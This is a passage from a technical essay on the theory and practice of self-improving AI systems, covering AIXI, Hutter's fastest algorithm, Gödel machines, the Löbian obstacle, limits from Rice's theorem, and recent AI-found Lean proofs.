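Universal search does not work for an agent that has to collect reward over its whole life, because testing a single way of behaving could use up that life. The agent has to predict what its actions will lead to. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines an ideal agent for this case, called AIXI. In each cycle k, it performs an action yₖ and receives an input xₖ, which includes a reward rₖ. It chooses its action by this formula, in which the braces show what each operation ranges over and m is the last cycle:

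yₖ = arg max{yₖ} Σ{xₖ} max{yₖ₊₁} Σ{xₖ₊₁} … max{yₘ} Σ{xₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(y₁x₁ … yₘxₘ)

ξ(y₁x₁ … yₘxₘ) = Σ 2^(−l(q)), over all programs q that output x₁ … xₘ when given y₁ … yₘ

Each program q is a possible environment, and shorter programs get more weight. The sums in the first line average over the inputs the agent might receive, and the maxima encode the assumption that it will choose the best action at every later step. "Arg max" selects the action that leads to the highest total.

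For example, suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen so far, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter program has 8 times the weight of the longer one. Action A earns 1 unit of reward if the shorter program is the true environment, and action B earns 10 units if the longer one is. Otherwise, each action earns nothing. The weighted totals are 8 for A and 10 for B, so AIXI chooses B, even though B is much less likely to earn a reward.

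Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but he can prove only weaker results. One is that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that any agent can meet this standard, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI from a bad agent. Hutter's "heaven and hell" example shows why a stronger result is hard to prove. In one environment, one first action leads to a reward in every later cycle and the other leads to none. A second environment swaps the two actions, so no agent can choose correctly in both.

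No computer can run AIXI, because the formula depends on the output of every possible program, including those that never finish. A computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but it can never determine whether the guesses have settled.

AIXI(t,l) is Hutter's computable version. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action along with an estimate of the reward it will go on to earn. A bad program could output a huge estimate, so a set-up phase goes through every string of L bits and looks for proofs that a particular program never overestimates its reward. Only programs with such a proof remain. In every cycle, AIXI(t,l) runs all of them and performs the action with the highest estimate. The costs are

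set-up: O(L²·2^L) steps; each cycle: O(2^l·t) steps.

A 1,000-bit program is as long as 125 characters of plain text, but there are 2^1000, or about 10^301, programs of that length. The set-up takes even longer than the cycles, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. The method also excludes any program that acts well but whose estimates lack a short enough proof.

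### An algorithm within a factor of five of the fastest

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removes the large multiplying factor for problems that have a formal specification. Suppose we have a slow program that gives the right answers. Hutter's algorithm divides the computer's time among three processes:

- The first gets 10 percent of the time and goes through all proofs. It collects programs that provably give the same answers as the slow one, each with a provable limit t(x) on its running time for input x.
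- The second gets another 10 percent and calculates these limits for the input at hand.
- The third gets the remaining 80 percent and runs the program with the lowest limit found so far.

For any program that the first process can find, the total running time on input x is at most

5·t(x) + d·(time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where c and d do not depend on x. Universal search multiplies the running time of the best program by a huge number, whereas here the cost of finding the program is a single addition, c. For large enough inputs it hardly matters. If some undiscovered program could multiply two n × n matrices in a time proportional to n² log n, and a proof of this existed, Hutter's algorithm would already match it within a factor of about 5 on very large matrices.

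Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program, because a faster one always exists. The requirement of a proof also avoids this difficulty, since Hutter's algorithm is compared only with programs whose correctness and speed can be proved.

Hutter concedes that his bounds on c and d are "tremendous". The bound on c grows as 2^L·L² with the length L of the proof, so a proof of 1,000 bits puts it above 10^300 steps. Schmidhuber reports that Hutter later reduced the factor of 5 to barely more than 1, but this does not reduce c. Schmidhuber compares such results to an Olympic 100-metre race, where the last runner is also only a constant factor slower than the winner.

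### What the Gödel machine adds

These methods are ideal problem solvers in a certain sense, but they do not improve themselves recursively, because none of them changes the way it searches. Universal search uses the same prior for every problem. AIXI learns about its environment, but it evaluates the same formula in every cycle. AIXI(t,l) and Hutter's fastest algorithm both rely on a proof search that they cannot modify.

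A Gödel machine can rewrite its proof searcher, and so reduce even the constant factors that O() notation ignores. For instance, it might replace the uniform prior over proof techniques with one that gives each useful instruction a probability of 1/4. In the example above, that would cut the factor from 10^36 to 10^12.

But the machine must find the first such rewrite with its original searcher, at the original speed. If a technique of 5 instructions can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile, the slowdown factor is 64^5, or about a billion, which is manageable. If the technique takes 20 instructions, the machine will never find it. Rewriting the searcher can make later improvements faster to find, but finding the first one depends entirely on the prior that the designers chose.

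### Reusing earlier solutions

The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), which Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, reduces search time by reusing programs it has already found. It solves a series of tasks in order and stores each successful program permanently. On a new task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one and half on fresh programs, which can call the stored programs or copy and edit them. A program can also change the probabilities of its own later instructions while the search is still assembling it, which in effect changes the prior for the rest of that program. Schmidhuber calculates that OOPS is at most about 8 times slower than an ideal searcher with the same prior.

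He tested OOPS on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. A short recursive program can generate all these moves, but OOPS had to find that program. Starting from scratch on a personal computer, it could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week.

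Schmidhuber then gave OOPS 30 easier tasks before the Tower of Hanoi. In the n-th task, it had to write n ones followed by n twos. After about 0.3 days, it found a short recursive program that solved all of them. About three days into the experiment, it found a program of ten instructions that solved the Tower of Hanoi for three disks. The same program worked for every number of disks up to 30. All 60 tasks took four days, during which OOPS tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs in 679 billion time steps.

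The first three of the ten instructions made every instruction in the earlier program more likely to appear again. The other seven solved the puzzle. With this change, the complete program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^(−11). Without it, the seven instructions alone would have had a probability of only 4.5 × 10^(−14), and Schmidhuber estimates that finding them would have taken years. He estimates that the change sped up the search by a factor of roughly 1,000.

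The experiment is a clear example of a system that improves its own search, but much of the prior came from Schmidhuber. He picked the training tasks to teach recursion, and he raised the probabilities of several instructions by hand before each set of tasks. He calculates that the solution would have had a probability of 1.2 × 10^(−6) if he had used hindsight to allow only the seven necessary instructions. That is about 13,000 times higher than the probability OOPS achieved by learning. Useful pieces of code can also become harder to find as the number of stored programs grows.

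A Gödel machine could use OOPS inside its proof searcher to reuse techniques that have already proved a target theorem. Even then, each new solution can't require much new code beyond the old ones. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the limits of physics, might find an additional program of 200 bits in a minute, if the program runs for 10^20 steps. It would not find programs of 300 bits for centuries. In the language with 64 equally likely instructions, these programs would be about 33 and 50 instructions long.

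## What a system can prove about its successor

Some of the proofs a Gödel machine needs do not exist, so it could not find them even with unlimited time to search. The difficulty is greatest when a rewrite produces a successor that will also act on proofs, because the machine must then prove something about proofs in general, and two theorems of logic limit what it can prove.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

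Let T be a formal theory that covers arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. "T ⊢ φ" means that T proves the statement φ. Proofs are strings of symbols, and arithmetic can describe strings, so T contains a formula for the statement "T proves φ". Logicians write this formula as □φ.

The consistency of T is then the formula ¬□(0 = 1), "T does not prove that 0 equals 1". In these symbols, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is:

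If T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□(0 = 1).

Martin Löb published a more general theorem in 1955:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

The formula □φ → φ means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, T proves this formula only when T also proves φ. For example, if T cannot prove Goldbach's conjecture, then it also cannot prove the statement "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true".

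Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ". Then the larger theory formed by adding ¬φ to T as an axiom proves ¬□φ. If T does not prove φ, adding ¬φ to it causes no contradiction, so the larger theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Adding ¬φ to T produces a contradiction only if T already proves φ, so T proves φ.

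### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this result to self-improvement in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A *tiling* agent approves the construction of agents much like itself, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Fallenstein and Soares give a version in which every step is visible. It uses their agent that departs from a default action only with a proof, here in T, that the alternative is at least as good. A component called the *suggester* supplies the alternatives and the proofs. Now the suggester proposes building a successor of the same design, with a new default and a new suggester, that acts on proofs in a theory T′. The natural argument for approving it goes as follows:

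1. If the successor only ever took its default actions, the result would be at least as good as the present agent's default.
2. The successor's code lets it depart from its default only when it has a proof in T′ that the alternative is at least as good.
3. Whatever T′ proves about such comparisons is true.
4. The successor therefore does at least as well as its own default, and so at least as well as the present agent's default.

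Step 1 depends on the world and the new design, and we can assume that T proves it. The agent can prove step 2 by analysing the successor's code. Step 3 requires

T ⊢ (□′φ → φ) for every comparison φ,

where □′ means "T′ proves". If the successor uses the same theory, so that T′ = T, Löb's theorem applies, and T must already prove every one of these comparisons. They include "action a is at least as good as the successor's default" for every action a. T would therefore have to prove that the successor's default is the worst choice in every situation. This is the *Löbian obstacle*.

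The obstacle does not make the successor any worse. A person who believes the axioms of T can follow the four steps and correctly conclude that the successor is safe, but the agent cannot draw that conclusion because it may use only what T proves.

The agent can still establish □φ → φ for a particular φ by proving φ itself, so it could approve a successor whose every decision it had worked out in advance. But the usual reason for building a better successor is that it will make decisions the present agent cannot work out. An account of trust between agents must therefore allow for the possibility that the first cannot predict what the second will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the *Vingean Principle*, a name taken from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

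Giving the agent an axiom that its own proofs are reliable does not solve the problem, because by Gödel's theorem the resulting theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also explain the failure without formal logic, using what they call the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some time but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

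An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot take step 3 of this argument, so it presses the button immediately. The obstacle prevents a terrible decision as well as good ones, and any way around it must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

### Weaker theories and limited guarantees

The simplest way round the obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent using T₇ can then complete step 3 for a successor that uses T₆, which can do the same for one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the system uses T₀ and can no longer make this argument. Designers could start with a larger n but would still have to fix the number of rewrites in advance.

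Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is reliable, so an agent can move along the sequence forever. But each proof covers only statements of the form "for every time t, ψ(t) holds", where a program can check ψ(t) for any given t. If the environment is computable, ψ(t) can be "the AI does not destroy the world up to time t".

A comparison of utilities over an infinite future does not seem to have this form, but Fallenstein and Soares show how to rewrite it. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts with a weight γₜ, and that the weights have a finite sum. Then action a is at least as good as the default if, for all times N and M,

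Σ(t ≤ N) γₜ·aₜ + Σ(t > N) γₜ ≥ Σ(t ≤ M) γₜ·dₜ,

where aₜ and dₜ are the expected rewards at step t under the action and the default. The second sum is the most that the action could still earn after time N. A program can check the inequality for any given N and M, provided that it can compute the rewards and weights.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a construction, *parametric polymorphism*, in which every generation uses the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and its extra axioms state that whatever it proves about κ is true of κ − 1, if κ is above 0. Suppose a successor acts only on proofs that its actions are safe for κ steps. The present agent can conclude that the successor will be safe for κ − 1 steps. One safe step now brings the total to κ, which is the guarantee the agent itself needs. Löb's theorem does not apply, because a proof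 about κ yields only the weaker claim about κ − 1. The agent can prove safety only up to the unspecified horizon κ, not for the whole future.

These constructions are far from a practical design. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares worked, had a more modest aim for its software experiments with theorem provers that reason about themselves. MIRI's account, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes them as a demonstration that "useful reflection is possible in practice", meant to encourage better tools for verifying safety-critical systems that adapt.

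### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent might also avoid the obstacle by assigning probabilities to statements about itself instead of proving them. Paul Christiano proposed such a system at a MIRI workshop, and a draft paper followed in 2013. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the participants spent a week showing that successive versions would fail, and found one that seemed to work a day after the workshop was due to end. In this system, an agent can know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. This inexactness avoids contradiction, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox returns in almost the same form.

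Demski and colleagues start from agents that maximise expected utility. They say one agent *trusts* another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them trusts its own later decisions, and so has no motive to change them.

Their agents follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. One version, UDT 1.0, chooses an action for one observation at a time, while the other, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy, a plan for every possible observation, in a single calculation.

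The proof for UDT 1.1 is short and assumes that the world is *fair*, meaning that utility depends on what the agent does and not on whether it modified itself to do it. In a fair world, every policy that involves self-modification has the same expected utility as some policy that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation, and no decision has to rely on a later one.

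UDT 1.0 has to rely on its other decisions, and it can fail to coordinate them. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. An agent that expects its other choice to be red will choose red. It would then gain by modifying itself into an agent that plans both choices together.

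One theorem for UDT 1.0 simply assumes such problems away. A second replaces that assumption with several narrower ones:

- A self-modification changes only one later decision and cannot force further modifications.
- Changing a decision in this way is worth exactly as much as making that decision unmodified.
- The agent knows that its later decisions will follow UDT 1.0, and expects them to fit well with its present one.
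- Without knowing which action it will choose later, the agent estimates the value of that action at least as highly as if it had worked the choice out.

The last assumption is the strongest. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean Principle.

Both versions of the theorem show that an agent has no reason to change its decision rule. This helps preserve a safety property, but it does not explain how the agent would recognise a better algorithm. An agent that could do all the calculations in UDT would have little need for a better one. Real systems improve themselves largely because they have not worked out the consequences of what they know, and Demski and colleagues leave a tiling theorem for such agents as an open problem.

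### The obstacle and the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also applies to Gödel machines. A Gödel machine cannot prove the consistency of the theory it would share with a successor Gödel machine. It could switch to a successor with a weaker theory, but they consider that undesirable. They also object that the machine cannot rule out a lucky contradiction that would make its unmodified future better than any rewrite.

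The target theorem only compares the utility of switching with the utility of carrying on, and does not mention consistency. The strength of the argument therefore depends on what each side of the comparison requires the machine to prove about later proofs.

If the rewrite deletes the proof searcher, as in the example of the machine that presses a lever for the rest of its lifetime, the new program will never act on a proof. Step 3 of the natural argument is then unnecessary, which removes the obstacle.

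If the rewrite installs a better problem solver but keeps the proof searcher, the left side of the target theorem depends on everything the searcher does afterwards. By the natural argument, the machine cannot prove that the searcher will never "prove" a false target theorem and install a disastrous program. The unmodified machine runs the same risk, but the two risks do not simply cancel, because the two machines search at different times and with different memory contents.

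Later mistakes would cancel out of the comparison between switching to the new program and keeping the old one if the two futures matched step for step. Suppose every operation slightly reduces the reward, as Schmidhuber's reward axioms allow. A new subroutine returns the same results as the old one with half the operations, then idles without losing reward until the old one would have finished. If everything else stays the same, any later mistake occurs in both futures at the same moment. The new program then earns more reward by exactly the amount the skipped operations would have lost, and the machine can prove this without assuming that any later proof is correct. However, the machine must leave the saved time unused, and because proof techniques can read its code, it must also prove that the changed code will not lead them to different results.

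Schmidhuber answers worries about later rewrites by saying that a target theorem already covers them. The theorem does cover them, which is also why it is so hard to prove for a machine that keeps improving itself.

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of every length, but a machine with only N steps left to run can use only proofs that take at most N steps to write down. If its axioms reduce every target theorem to a finite calculation, it needs to establish only the finite fact that no proof this short leads to a false one. This is not strictly impossible, since in principle the machine could check every such proof, but there are so many that the check would take far longer than N steps.

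### Rice's theorem

The other limits come from the theory of computation and apply to every automatic acceptance rule, whether or not it uses proofs. Henry Gordon Rice proved the basic result in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

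For example, suppose a program D could always decide whether a given program outputs 1 on input 0. For any program M, one can write a new program that runs M to the end and then outputs 1. The new program outputs 1 if and only if M stops, so D could be used to decide whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. "Performs better than the current version" is usually a property of what a program computes, so Rice's theorem covers it too.

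Schmidhuber's reply, that a Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life, is correct but limited in scope. Rice's theorem does not cover what a program does within a million steps, because anyone can run it for that long and check. The theorem does rule out an acceptance rule that always gives an answer and is always right, but a Gödel machine does not need to decide every case. It can search for a proof without ever reaching a verdict, and for many programs, such as a faster sorting routine, a proof exists.

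### A candidate that depends on its own verdict

Moser and colleagues make this general impossibility concrete by constructing a specific program that defeats a given automatic acceptance rule, which they call a *gate*. A gate takes the current program p and a candidate q, always finishes, and accepts or rejects q. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. The current program outputs 0 and so scores 0, which means a candidate is an improvement exactly when it scores 1.

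The candidate q obtains its own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible. It then runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

| The gate's verdict on q | Output of q | Score of q | The gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | It accepts a program that is no improvement |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | It rejects a real improvement |

The gate always finishes, so q does too, and one of the two rows must apply. The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and is higher for some programs than for others. Moser and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof that Lean, a proof assistant, can check.

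A less demanding gate, which only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals if the list contains any, also fails. The list can begin with a candidate that outputs 0 if the gate selects it and 1 otherwise, and the rest can be copies of p. If the gate selects the first candidate, it has selected a program that scores 0. If it does not, it has missed the only improvement in the list.

Randomness doesn't help. If a gate that tosses coins were wrong at most a third of the time on any pair, an ordinary program could go through all the possible coin tosses and return the more common verdict. That program would be a perfect gate without randomness, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an improver to construct q, but q still exists, and the improver can learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults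 a person, because such a gate is no longer a program.

This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that self-improvement is impossible or that improvers will normally produce such candidates. It leaves designers two main options.

Designers can give up one of the two guarantees. A gate that requires a proof in a sound theory never accepts a false improvement, but it misses infinitely many real ones. A program can list everything that has a proof, but no program can list all the real improvements, because p may score 0 by running forever, which no general method can confirm. Designers can also ask for proofs of something narrower than improvement. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that every change a program makes to itself should carry a proof, so that chosen properties of the system continue to hold.

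The other option is to limit the test. A gate that runs each of a fixed number of candidates for at most T steps can find every improvement in the score it measures. A candidate can no longer defeat the gate by running it, because the gate takes more than T steps and a candidate that does not finish within T steps scores 0.

But a perfect gate for a limited test can still approve a steady decline. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the first program solves all of them, but each too slowly for the time limit. Its measured score is 0, although its true score is 10. Each new version solves one more task within the limit and can no longer solve another at all. After five rounds, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. Every update passed the gate without any deception. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit, which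 would expose the loss in this example.

### When a learner can do without its teacher

A system can also improve by learning from a teacher, such as a person or a stronger model, before working alone. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) asks when such a system can be certain that it no longer needs the teacher. Passing a series of tests may not establish this, even if the teacher never makes a mistake.

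In Lu's example, the learner has to work out a hidden rule about whole numbers. It knows that the rule selects some of a number's last three binary digits, adds them, and answers 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. It doesn't know which digits the rule selects. Suppose the true rule uses the last two digits, and the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6:

| Number | Last three binary digits | True rule: last two digits | Rival rule: third digit from the end |
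|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

The two rules agree on all three questions, so the learner cannot know which is right. The third question was wasted because the answer for 6 follows from the answers for 3 and 5. The binary digits of 6 are the sum of the digits of 3 and 5, if 1 + 1 counts as 0. If the learner asks about 1 instead of 6, only the true rule remains, and the learner can answer correctly for every whole number without the teacher.

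Lu proves the general version for rules of this type. The learner can safely drop the teacher exactly when its questions *span* the space of features, meaning it can build every combination of features by adding those it has asked about. With r independent features, r questions are enough, and no method can guarantee success with fewer. The learner may rewrite the part of itself that chooses questions. A fixed guard rejects any question whose answer the learner could already work out and substitutes a useful one from a list supplied in advance.

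Using the guard requires knowing beforehand which combinations of features can occur. This is obvious for the last three digits, but Lu proves that no program can work it out for every feature definable in code. For example, a feature could be 1 for the number n if a certain program stops at exactly step n, and 0 otherwise. Anyone can calculate it for a given n, but knowing whether it is ever 1 requires knowing whether the program ever stops.

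The theorem still allows exact guarantees where designers understand the task's structure well enough to supply this information. Without it, a learner can settle for a low error rate on the inputs it expects. In Lu's simulations, where only 1 percent of inputs came from the full range of features, a statistical test that allowed up to 2 percent error released the learner from its teacher in 91 percent of trials. A learner that waited for its random inputs to span the whole space was released in only 5 percent, while one that could ask the right questions from a supplied list always succeeded.

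## Attempts to build machines that change themselves by proof

Despite the limits set by logic, a machine could still justify many rewrites by proof, such as a faster sorting routine. But by late 2013, the most direct attempt to build a Gödel machine had produced only a platform for self-modifying programs, not a machine that could prove its own rewrites worthwhile. AI has since become very good at finding formal proofs, so a proof can often be found when a new program only has to do the same job faster. The obstacle now is that nobody knows how to write down all the true axioms a proof would need for a system that learns from the world.

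### What ran and what stayed on paper

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) considers whether unlimited self-improvement is possible at all, after half a century of failed attempts, but does not build or design a system. Learning programs had improved for a while and then stalled so often that some researchers called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, mainly because the scientific community keeps improving its own methods with no visible limit, and a machine could in principle imitate that community. This argument by analogy does not explain how a program would recognise an improvement.

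Hall also reports Lou Steinberg's explanation of why research on automatic programming had faded since the 1980s. Steinberg, a colleague, thought that a specification much simpler than the program itself can be understood only with arbitrary knowledge of the real world. A proof that one program is better than another also needs a specification.

Bas Steunebrink and Jürgen Schmidhuber did set out to build a Gödel machine. Their chapter in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) restates the target theorem in a form closer to code. It uses a *continuation*, a data structure that represents what a program will do next. The machine has to find a state s, a time t and a program *switchprog* for which

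u(s, {wait until t; run switchprog}) > u(s, {run scheduler}).

The scheduler divides time between the problem solver and the proof searcher, so the right side is the value of continuing as usual. As in the original design, the machine evaluates both sides with its current utility function.

*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is an interview about the part that ran, a programming system called Sleight. It consists of a compiler for the language Scheme and a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer. Code running on Sleight can read and change the virtual machine's internal registers, which include the code's own source and its calls in progress. It has about 50 million opportunities per second to do so on an average desktop computer. A process can easily cripple itself this way, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

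Automated theorem provers usually assume that the facts they reason about stay fixed while they reason, but a program that reasons about its own memory changes that memory at every step. To handle this, Sleight by default interrupts a process during inspection. It can also let the process resume at once and keep a pointer to the captured state.

Sleight therefore demonstrated self-inspection and self-modification, but none of its rewrites was justified by proof. A proof searcher would have needed a formal description of how Sleight executes instructions, encoded in a program running on Sleight. Steunebrink was still working on this, and he saw Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would handle running code that contained the prover itself. He told Muehlhauser he was "not too optimistic" that programming an "ultimate algorithm" and then just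 waiting would work out.

Steunebrink also worked on AERA, a system that changes itself without proofs. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, including Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, describe it in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013). AERA starts from a small "seed" of hand-written code. As it runs, it builds models of its environment and itself, adds components, and discards those that perform poorly. Nivel and colleagues assume that its knowledge, time and memory will always be insufficient, so they expect only a "best effort" from it. They also bar AERA from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, because such a rewrite might let it break the constraints its designers set.

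A prototype of AERA learned to take part in real-time dialogue with people by observing such dialogue. The more ambitious aims, such as learning many unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar environments, remained design goals. Learning to hold a dialogue also doesn't show that the system became better at learning.

### The easiest improvement to prove

Proof is most practical when a new program must give the same outputs as the old one at a lower cost. Suppose a system contains a routine that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

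- Program A starts with a total of 0 and adds 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, one at a time.
- Program B calculates n(n + 1)/2.

Replacing A with B requires two proofs. The first is that the programs are equivalent, which follows by induction. Both return 0 for n = 0. If they agree for some n, then for the next number A returns

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2,

which is also what B returns.

The second proof concerns the number of operations each program performs, counting every comparison, addition, multiplication and halving as one. A adds to its total n times, advances its counter n times, and checks n + 1 times whether it has finished, for a total of 3n + 1 operations. B, the new program, always takes 3. For n = 1,000, that is 3 operations instead of 3,001.

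Both proofs are valid, but installing B could still be a mistake, because the equivalence proof is about whole numbers with no size limit. Many computers store a number in 64 bits, and a result of 2^64 or more wraps around, starting again from zero. For n = 2^32, the correct sum is 2^63 + 2^31, which fits, and A returns it. B first calculates n(n + 1) = 2^64 + 2^32, which wraps around to 2^32. It then halves this and returns 2^31, or about 2 billion instead of 9 quintillion.

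A third program, C, avoids this by halving whichever of n and n + 1 is even before it multiplies. It agrees with A for every n below 2^64 − 1. C takes 4 operations, which is fewer than A takes from n = 2 upward but more than the 1 operation A takes for n = 0. If the rest of the system nearly always calls the routine with n = 0, replacing A with C makes the system slower. Even in this tiny example, proving that a change is an improvement requires a correct description of the hardware and some knowledge of the inputs.

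Verified compilers already guarantee equivalence for much larger programs. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a machine-checked proof that its optimisations preserve the behaviour of the source program. The proof doesn't establish that the optimised code is faster, so developers time it to find out.

The developers of CakeML, another verified compiler, ran it on its own source code inside a proof assistant, so the resulting machine code also came with a proof. This is self-application justified by proof, but it is not self-improvement, because the proof requires the new compiler to treat other programs just as the old one did.

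Engineers also use proof to check some software in everyday use. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, lists a July 2026 report by Microsoft Research on using Lean to verify production code in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Cryptography suits this approach because a published standard can define the correct output for every input.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that write Lean proofs and modify themselves. Lean can certify each proof the agents write. But an edit to an agent is an improvement only if the agent then proves more theorems, and a benchmark score is only evidence of that.

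### AI can now find the proofs

A Gödel machine searching blindly could take some 40 quadrillion years to find a proof technique of 20 instructions. Trained models have made the search for proofs much faster. *FLT* (Xena, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. It was the last theorem left to formalise on a well-known list of 100. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) studies an AI-generated method that multiplies large numbers faster than most experts had thought possible. Harvey concludes that an automated system can now solve hard mathematical problems "far better than any human".

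One recent result concerns how many operations an algorithm needs, as a target theorem often would. The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and since 1965 the standard method, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), has taken about N log N operations for N samples. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a proof, checked in Lean, that this can be reduced to N(log N)^(1/2 + ε) for any ε above 0. It also proved that no method can use fewer than a constant times N√(log N) operations.

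This lower bound would be especially useful to a Gödel machine, which has to compare each rewrite with everything its old proof searcher might still find. Lower bounds are normally very hard to prove, but they can settle this comparison by ruling out whole classes of better programs at once.

Even so, Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, expects little practical change. The theorem bounds only the number of "gates", which each form a weighted sum of two values. That number excludes the time spent moving data and reading memory, which dominates in real FFT programs. With a million samples, the FFT's factor of log N is roughly 20, and the new bound would cut it to roughly 4.5. The saving is therefore at most four- or fivefold, ignoring constants, which the paper doesn't give. Given this theorem, a Gödel machine still couldn't prove that it should replace its own FFT without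 an explicit program and true axioms about its memory.

The formal statement must also match what people meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In this case, anyone attempting a proof would soon notice the mistake, because no proof of a false statement will compile.

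A statement that is true but too weak is harder to notice. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, but the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but an acceptance rule that only checked whether the code compiled would not distinguish these papers from those whose code does state the main theorem.

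Just reading the statement can be a big job. Xena reports that the definitions behind a formal classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, run to about 5,600 lines. A utility function for a machine acting in the world would probably depend on many more definitions, of things much less clear-cut than groups.

Checking a proof also takes time and memory. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile the 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, then succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A Gödel machine spends part of its own lifetime on such work, so an improvement with an enormous proof may not be worth proving.

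### The axioms a learning system lacks

When a program only has to become faster, its old version serves as the specification for the new one. A learning system improves by giving different answers, so something other than its old version has to define which answers are better.

A machine can prove that a spam filter sorts 950 of 1,000 saved messages correctly and that a retrained version sorts 970 correctly. It has the weights of each network, so it can compute each output in a finite number of steps, and people have already labelled the messages. But the new filter is meant to sort next month's messages. To prove anything about those, the machine needs an axiom that connects them to the saved ones, such as the assumption that both come from the same probability distribution. If spammers change their methods to get past the filter, this axiom is false.

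Lean wouldn't catch the error, because it only checks whether a conclusion follows from the axioms. It can also list the axioms a theorem uses. The Fourier theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. A theorem about next month's mail would need at least one more, about how spammers behave, and no proof checker can test whether that axiom is true.

Designers could choose weaker axioms, which are more likely to be true. It may be safe to assume that some computable process generates the messages, but that isn't enough to prove which filter will do better. An axiom strong enough for that proof is much more likely to be wrong. Nivel and colleagues avoid choosing between weak and strong axioms by assuming that nobody can fully describe the environment in advance.

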